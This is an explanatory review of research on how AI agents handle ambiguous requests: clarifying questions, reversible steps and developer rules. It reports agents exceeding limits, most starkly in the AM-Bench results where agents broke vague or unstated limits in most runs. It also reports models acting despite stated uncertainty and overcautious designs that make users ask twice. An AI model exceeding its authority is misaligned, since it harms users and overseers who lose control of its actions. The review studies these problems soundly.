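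Some evidence suggests that models hold more information than they write down. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability included everything the model had inferred about the patient, adding the diagnosis should not improve predictions of whether the patient had the condition. It improved them in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Adding the diagnosis reduced prediction error by an average of 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, but only 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1.

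Other results suggest that the gap is small in capable models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in medicine, a game of hidden roles, and social science. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to place a bet. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power that the researchers could get from all the other responses. Weaker models were less consistent and often needed a higher probability to act when the same choice was described as a bet.

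Both studies concern facts with two possible answers, not a user's goals, and a probability can predict a decision without causing it. Smolin and Wilder came closer to showing a causal effect by having models reason about a case several times, then asking for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Text a model has already written can therefore change its later estimates, so a list might influence an agent for better or worse.

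The closest evidence about interpreting a person comes from a puzzle game. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied models that had to identify which of 24 pieces a person was describing. When the researchers separately asked for a probability for each piece, the expected calibration error was 0.15, compared with 0.44 for the probabilities the model had assigned to the words of its action. But the models asked for clarification on only 3.5 to 16.7 per cent of turns and acted on most of the turns where they were least certain.

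This supports the worry that stated doubt does not lead to cautious behaviour, although the models acted without access to those probabilities. It is also a reason to have a separate program read the list and decide when the agent must stop, for example by applying a threshold to a written score. The program would still depend on the quality of the list. Similar-looking pieces raised the models' error rate from 19 to 50 per cent but barely changed their stated uncertainty.

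There is also some support for doing without lists. In Ma and colleagues' test, the model without a list did about as well as those with one when nobody supplied the candidates. In the flight-booking study, a small model learned to update its recommendations by imitating a Bayesian program's choices, without a written list of tastes. *LAMB* (2026) stores several hypotheses as internal representations instead of text. In its example, an agent looking for a bowl keeps the position of a lamp, which the hypotheses share, and shifts its guesses away from drawers it has found empty. But those hypotheses are about where things are, and a user could not read them to correct a mistaken one.

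I think the best argument for a written list, even with a model that doesn't need one, is that people can check it. A user who sees "delete 51 per cent, archive 40 per cent" can correct it before the agent deletes any files, and a researcher can compare it with what users wanted. A designer can separately test whether the agent uses the list by swapping the probabilities of deletion and archiving, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged, and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

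## Asking, reversible steps and limits on authority (2023–2026)

An agent that has written down two likely readings of a request can ask the user, look for more evidence, or take a step that does little harm if the reading it judges more likely is wrong. Researchers have mostly studied asking the user, usually on software tasks, where automatic tests can check the finished work.

### What a question is worth

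In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 real issues (bug reports and similar requests) from open-source software projects into summaries that left out details such as code and error messages. Agents worked from the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary with a simulated user who had the full issue and could answer questions about it. In the last case, the prompt required agents to ask questions because they rarely did otherwise.

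All six models solved significantly more issues when they asked questions, up to 74 per cent more than with the summary alone. When asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the score it got with the full issues, compared with 59 per cent for Deepseek-v2 and 54 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B.

Asking real users would probably help less. The simulated user always replied, knew everything in the issue and could even name the files that needed changing. The summaries also left out more information than real vague issues usually do, so questions could recover more.

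Asking more questions did not reliably help. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four, but they got about the same amount of new information. Claude searched the code first and asked only about what it could not find. Deepseek-v2 asked immediately, often about technical details that a user might not know. In the audit case, an agent should likewise look for a retention policy before asking the user about one.

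### Asking at the wrong times

In another experiment, the agents received either the full issue or the summary and could choose whether to ask questions. A mild prompt told them they could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one told them asking was critical to success. Here, a needless question is one an agent asked when it had the full issue, and a missed question is a failure to ask when it had only the summary.

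| Model | Needless, mild prompt | Missed, mild prompt | Needless, strong prompt | Missed, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Encouraging most models to ask questions changed how often they asked but didn't make them much better at judging when to ask. With the strong prompt, Llama asked about nearly everything. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds, asking when it didn't need to and failing to ask when it did.

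The number of missed questions may be overstated, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions asked in the first three turns. An agent that searched the code for longer before asking would have counted as silent, even though searching first made Claude's questions efficient. The definition of a needless question is also crude. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, separately flags questions that repeat earlier ones, questions about information already in the request, and sets of questions that are too large for the improvement they bring.

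### Limits that nobody mentioned

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks. Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. The constraints were limits on what the agent could do, such as data it was not allowed to open. The study paired five models with four harnesses, the software that runs a model's tools and decides what the model sees, and collected 20,160 runs.

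| What was wrong with the request | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, the agents usually left the work unfinished, which a user would notice. They finished as often as ever when the limits were missing, but almost always did something they should not have done.

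The zero in the last row is largely due to the test's design. The evaluators enforced limits that the request no longer mentioned, and the designers supplied tools that broke those limits. A new employee might have made the same mistakes. The row for vague limits is fairer evidence against the agents. Those requests mentioned a restriction but left its scope unclear, and the agents still broke it more than half the time.

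Agents seldom asked questions. Across the six incomplete versions, they did so in 26.6 per cent of runs with one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent with the other three. Nobody answered these questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of an answer by replacing each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version. By this estimate, success rises from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal is missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when the limits are missing. These estimates may be too high because they assume that one reply would supply everything missing.

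Asking better questions will do little to keep agents within their authority, because an agent that doesn't suspect a limit has no reason to ask about it.

### Choosing what to ask

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, proposed a way to choose a question when no list of goals exists. In their main test, it worked like this:

1. The model writes 20 possible solutions that fit the request so far.
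2. It writes five possible questions.
3. It works out how each question would be answered if each solution were the one the user wanted.
4. It asks the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly, adds the user's reply to the request and starts again.

The score in step 4 is the expected information gain, as in Mirsky and colleagues' questions about plans. For solutions h and replies a, it is

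EIG = H(h) − Σ P(a) · H(h | a)

Suppose that all N solutions are equally likely and that nₐ of them lead to reply a. The uncertainty is then log₂ N before the reply and log₂ nₐ after it, so

EIG = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) · log₂ nₐ = −Σ (nₐ/N) · log₂ (nₐ/N)

Without a plan library, the model has to generate the candidates itself. Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the answer could be any animal. Choosing questions by their score found the right animal sooner than asking GPT-3.5 Turbo for its best question. Treating the sampled animals as equally likely also worked better than using the model's own probabilities, which suggests those probabilities were a poor guide to the other player's choice.

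The advantage shrank with GPT-4o mini, a more capable model, so the method may add less to current models. It also assumes that users know the answer and give it truthfully. Equal weights are riskier for requests than for animals, because an agent could use its one question on an interpretation that almost no user intends.

A question can be informative without helping the agent choose what to do. If the agent in the audit case wrote 20 plans, half might produce Word files and half PDFs. Asking about the format would then gain 1 bit of information but would not help the agent choose between deletion and archiving. With the payoffs used earlier for the audit request, archiving without a question was worth about 7.8. Asking about the format first would reduce that to 5.8, while asking about deletion would raise it to 8. The method can subtract a penalty for each question, but it includes no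 rule for whether to ask at all or when to stop. Van Beek and Cohen's rule, to ask only if the answer would change the response, would fill part of that gap.

### People often act and then check

People let a lot of ambiguity pass without asking about it, so they may be an imperfect standard for deciding when to ask. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations from a building task in Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure and gave instructions to another, the builder, who placed the blocks.

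The conversations contained 40 references marked as ambiguous, such as an unclear "this" or "the red end". Only one was close to the subject of a later clarification question. Many were harmless. For example, nobody needs to know exactly what "that" refers to in "that's perfect". The builders asked 182 clarification questions, mostly about the task itself, such as which colour to use or which way a row should run.

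Unlike the language models, they also often placed some blocks and then asked "like that?" In one case, the builder wrongly guessed what the architect meant by "the previous one", changed the blocks after being corrected, and then checked.

Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of the 16 ambiguous references to objects, while the builders had asked about none. But the models were required by their prompt to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, so the comparison is uneven. Madge and colleagues also did not measure whether any of the questions would have helped.

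A test that required an agent to ask about every ambiguous phrase would penalise ordinary, cooperative conversation. It would be better to judge the agent by its final result, how long it took and what mistakes it made along the way. Copying the builders would not be safe either. They could quickly remove a misplaced block, and the architect was there to object, whereas an agent might permanently delete files while the user is at lunch.

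### Rewarding a question for what follows

Training can discourage clarifying questions if it rewards each reply separately. Suppose a scorer gives a hypothetical 1 to a reply that does what the user wanted, 0 to one that does something else, and 0.3 to a clarifying question. A model with a 56 per cent chance of guessing the goal correctly would score 0.56 on average by guessing and 0.3 by asking, so it would learn to guess. If the scorer instead judged the result at the end of the conversation, asking could score higher. For example, if asking led to the right result 95 per cent of the time and the scorer deducted 0.05 for the user's trouble, asking would score 0.90 on average.

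*CollabLLM* (2025) changed the reward in this way. The training program simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply, then scores the whole conversation against the user's goal. A reply's reward is the average over those continuations:

reward = E[R(whole conversation | user's goal)]

Training can then reward a question for the better answer it makes possible. But the model also learns from whatever is unrealistic about the simulated user. If that user answers everything fully and never loses patience, the model will underestimate the drawbacks of asking. The benchmark in *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses a stricter simulated user, who reveals only what the model explicitly asks for.

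Kobalczyk and colleagues suggest that another reason models ask poor questions is that their training text contains few good ones. If so, changing the reward may not be enough, because a model also has to learn what a useful question looks like.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompts alone made models ask about every query or ask too vaguely. They trained a model with a reward for the information in the user's reply:

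gain = log₂ P(right answer | with the reply) − log₂ P(right answer | without it)

A separate, fixed model supplies the probabilities. The reward for a question is 1 bit if the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.4 to 0.8, and zero if the reply changes nothing. Their small model beat the strongest competing method, which used a larger model, across three sets of questions. This reward needs a known right answer, which is easy to supply for a factual question but not for a request to tidy a folder.

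Trained agents can become fairly good at recognising vague instructions. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of the vague instructions in its test, missing about one in seven. It correctly judged whether to ask on 84 per cent of all instructions, vague and clear.

### Acting before the goal is settled

An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, distinguishes this response from asking and from showing no sign of having noticed a problem. The user gets a result without waiting and can correct the assumption afterwards. This works well for a report, which the user will read anyway. It also works if the agent archives files and explains that it took "old" to mean "before 2023", but not if it permanently deletes them, because the user can't get them back.

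Some steps are useful whichever reading is right, as when the assistant in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' game opened the one door that led to both possible gems. The agent in the audit case could list every report more than three years old and mark the superseded drafts. The user could then delete or archive from that list. If the user meant the automatic emails, they will see the misunderstanding from the list before anything is lost.

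If the agent has to change something, it can choose a change that is easy to undo. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, suggests that agents make backups and do trial runs before an irreversible step, and record what they did and how to reverse it. It also favors changes that the agent can undo itself over those the user would have to undo.

A reversible step can still do harm. For example, if an agent archives files that the company had to delete, the company breaks its rules. Being able to undo a step helps the user only if the agent reports it.

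If a step can't be undone, it is safest for the harness to block it until the user gives permission. The block works even if the agent sees no reason to ask, which was the main problem with missing limits in Huang and colleagues' tests. How much the block helps depends on what information the user sees in the permission request. A user who wrongly believed that backups existed would learn of the mistake from "Permanently delete 212 files? There are no backups" but not from "Proceed?"

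Blocking everything would defeat the purpose. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions can teach users to approve every request automatically.

### What developers require

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules treats unclear requests differently in conversation and in agents' work. In conversation, a model should give an answer that suits several readings or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. An agent that is unsure of the user's goals should minimise any irreversible harm that a misunderstanding could cause. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

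To set the limits of the agent's authority, the agent and the user must share an understanding of which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause. The agent has to stay within those limits even if going beyond them seems to be in the user's interest.

One of OpenAI's examples applies this caution to a fairly clear request. A user asks an assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. The approved reply offers to list the newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails rather than delete them. This protects the user if the assistant picks the wrong emails, but a user who wanted them deleted has to ask twice.

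In another example, a user asks for a business trip to London and never mentions a budget. The assistant lists six items, one of which authorizes it to spend $4,000, and asks whether to go ahead. A "yes" is good evidence of permission only if the user has read the list. The same rules give the assistant's own messages no authority, so an agent cannot turn its proposal into an instruction just by writing it.

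Under OpenAI's rules, a model should assume positive intent and must not make itself an enforcer of the law, for instance by whistleblowing, so the agent in the audit case should not report the user on its own initiative. A model should also assume that users have goals like those of an average, reasonable person. Liu and colleagues blamed a similar assumption for models misreading unusual users, but OpenAI's version is only a default that instructions can override.

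Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. It describes users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them", which seems to give more weight to the word "delete" in the email example. Like OpenAI, Anthropic distinguishes the business that builds on a model from the person who uses it. In the audit case, a company could therefore prohibit permanent deletion in advance, so the agent would not have to infer the limit from an employee's request.

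Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft places human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This requirement directly addresses agents that break a limit to finish their work, but it can help only if the model knows the limit exists.

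None of these documents is evidence of how agents behave. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully reflect its rules.

### When to guess and when to ask

For everyday work, there is a strong case for acting on the most likely reading of a request. An agent can settle many doubts by looking at the files, and a user can often correct a wrong guess faster than they could have described everything in advance. If answering a question takes 30 seconds and correcting a mistake takes two minutes, guessing saves time whenever the agent is right more than three times in four. A question may also stop the work until morning if the user has gone home. Asking doesn't necessarily save the agent work either. Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 75 steps per issue when it could ask, up from 65.

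This case depends on the user noticing the mistake. Someone reading a draft will see that it covers the wrong product, but someone whose agent deleted the wrong reports may find out only when an auditor asks for them. A wrong guess can also affect later responses. Laban and colleagues found that models did worse after their own early answers, even once the user had repeated every instruction. If recovering the reports takes five hours, the agent has to be right more than 99.8 per cent of the time for guessing to take less time on average than asking a 30-second question. Nobody has shown that an agent's confidence about a user's goal is accurate enough for that.

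The choice also depends on whether the user is available. If they are, the agent in the audit case could read the retention policy, make its list and ask one question about permanent deletion. If they have left for the day and the policy sets no deadline, it could move the files to an archive and leave a note explaining what it did and how to delete the files.
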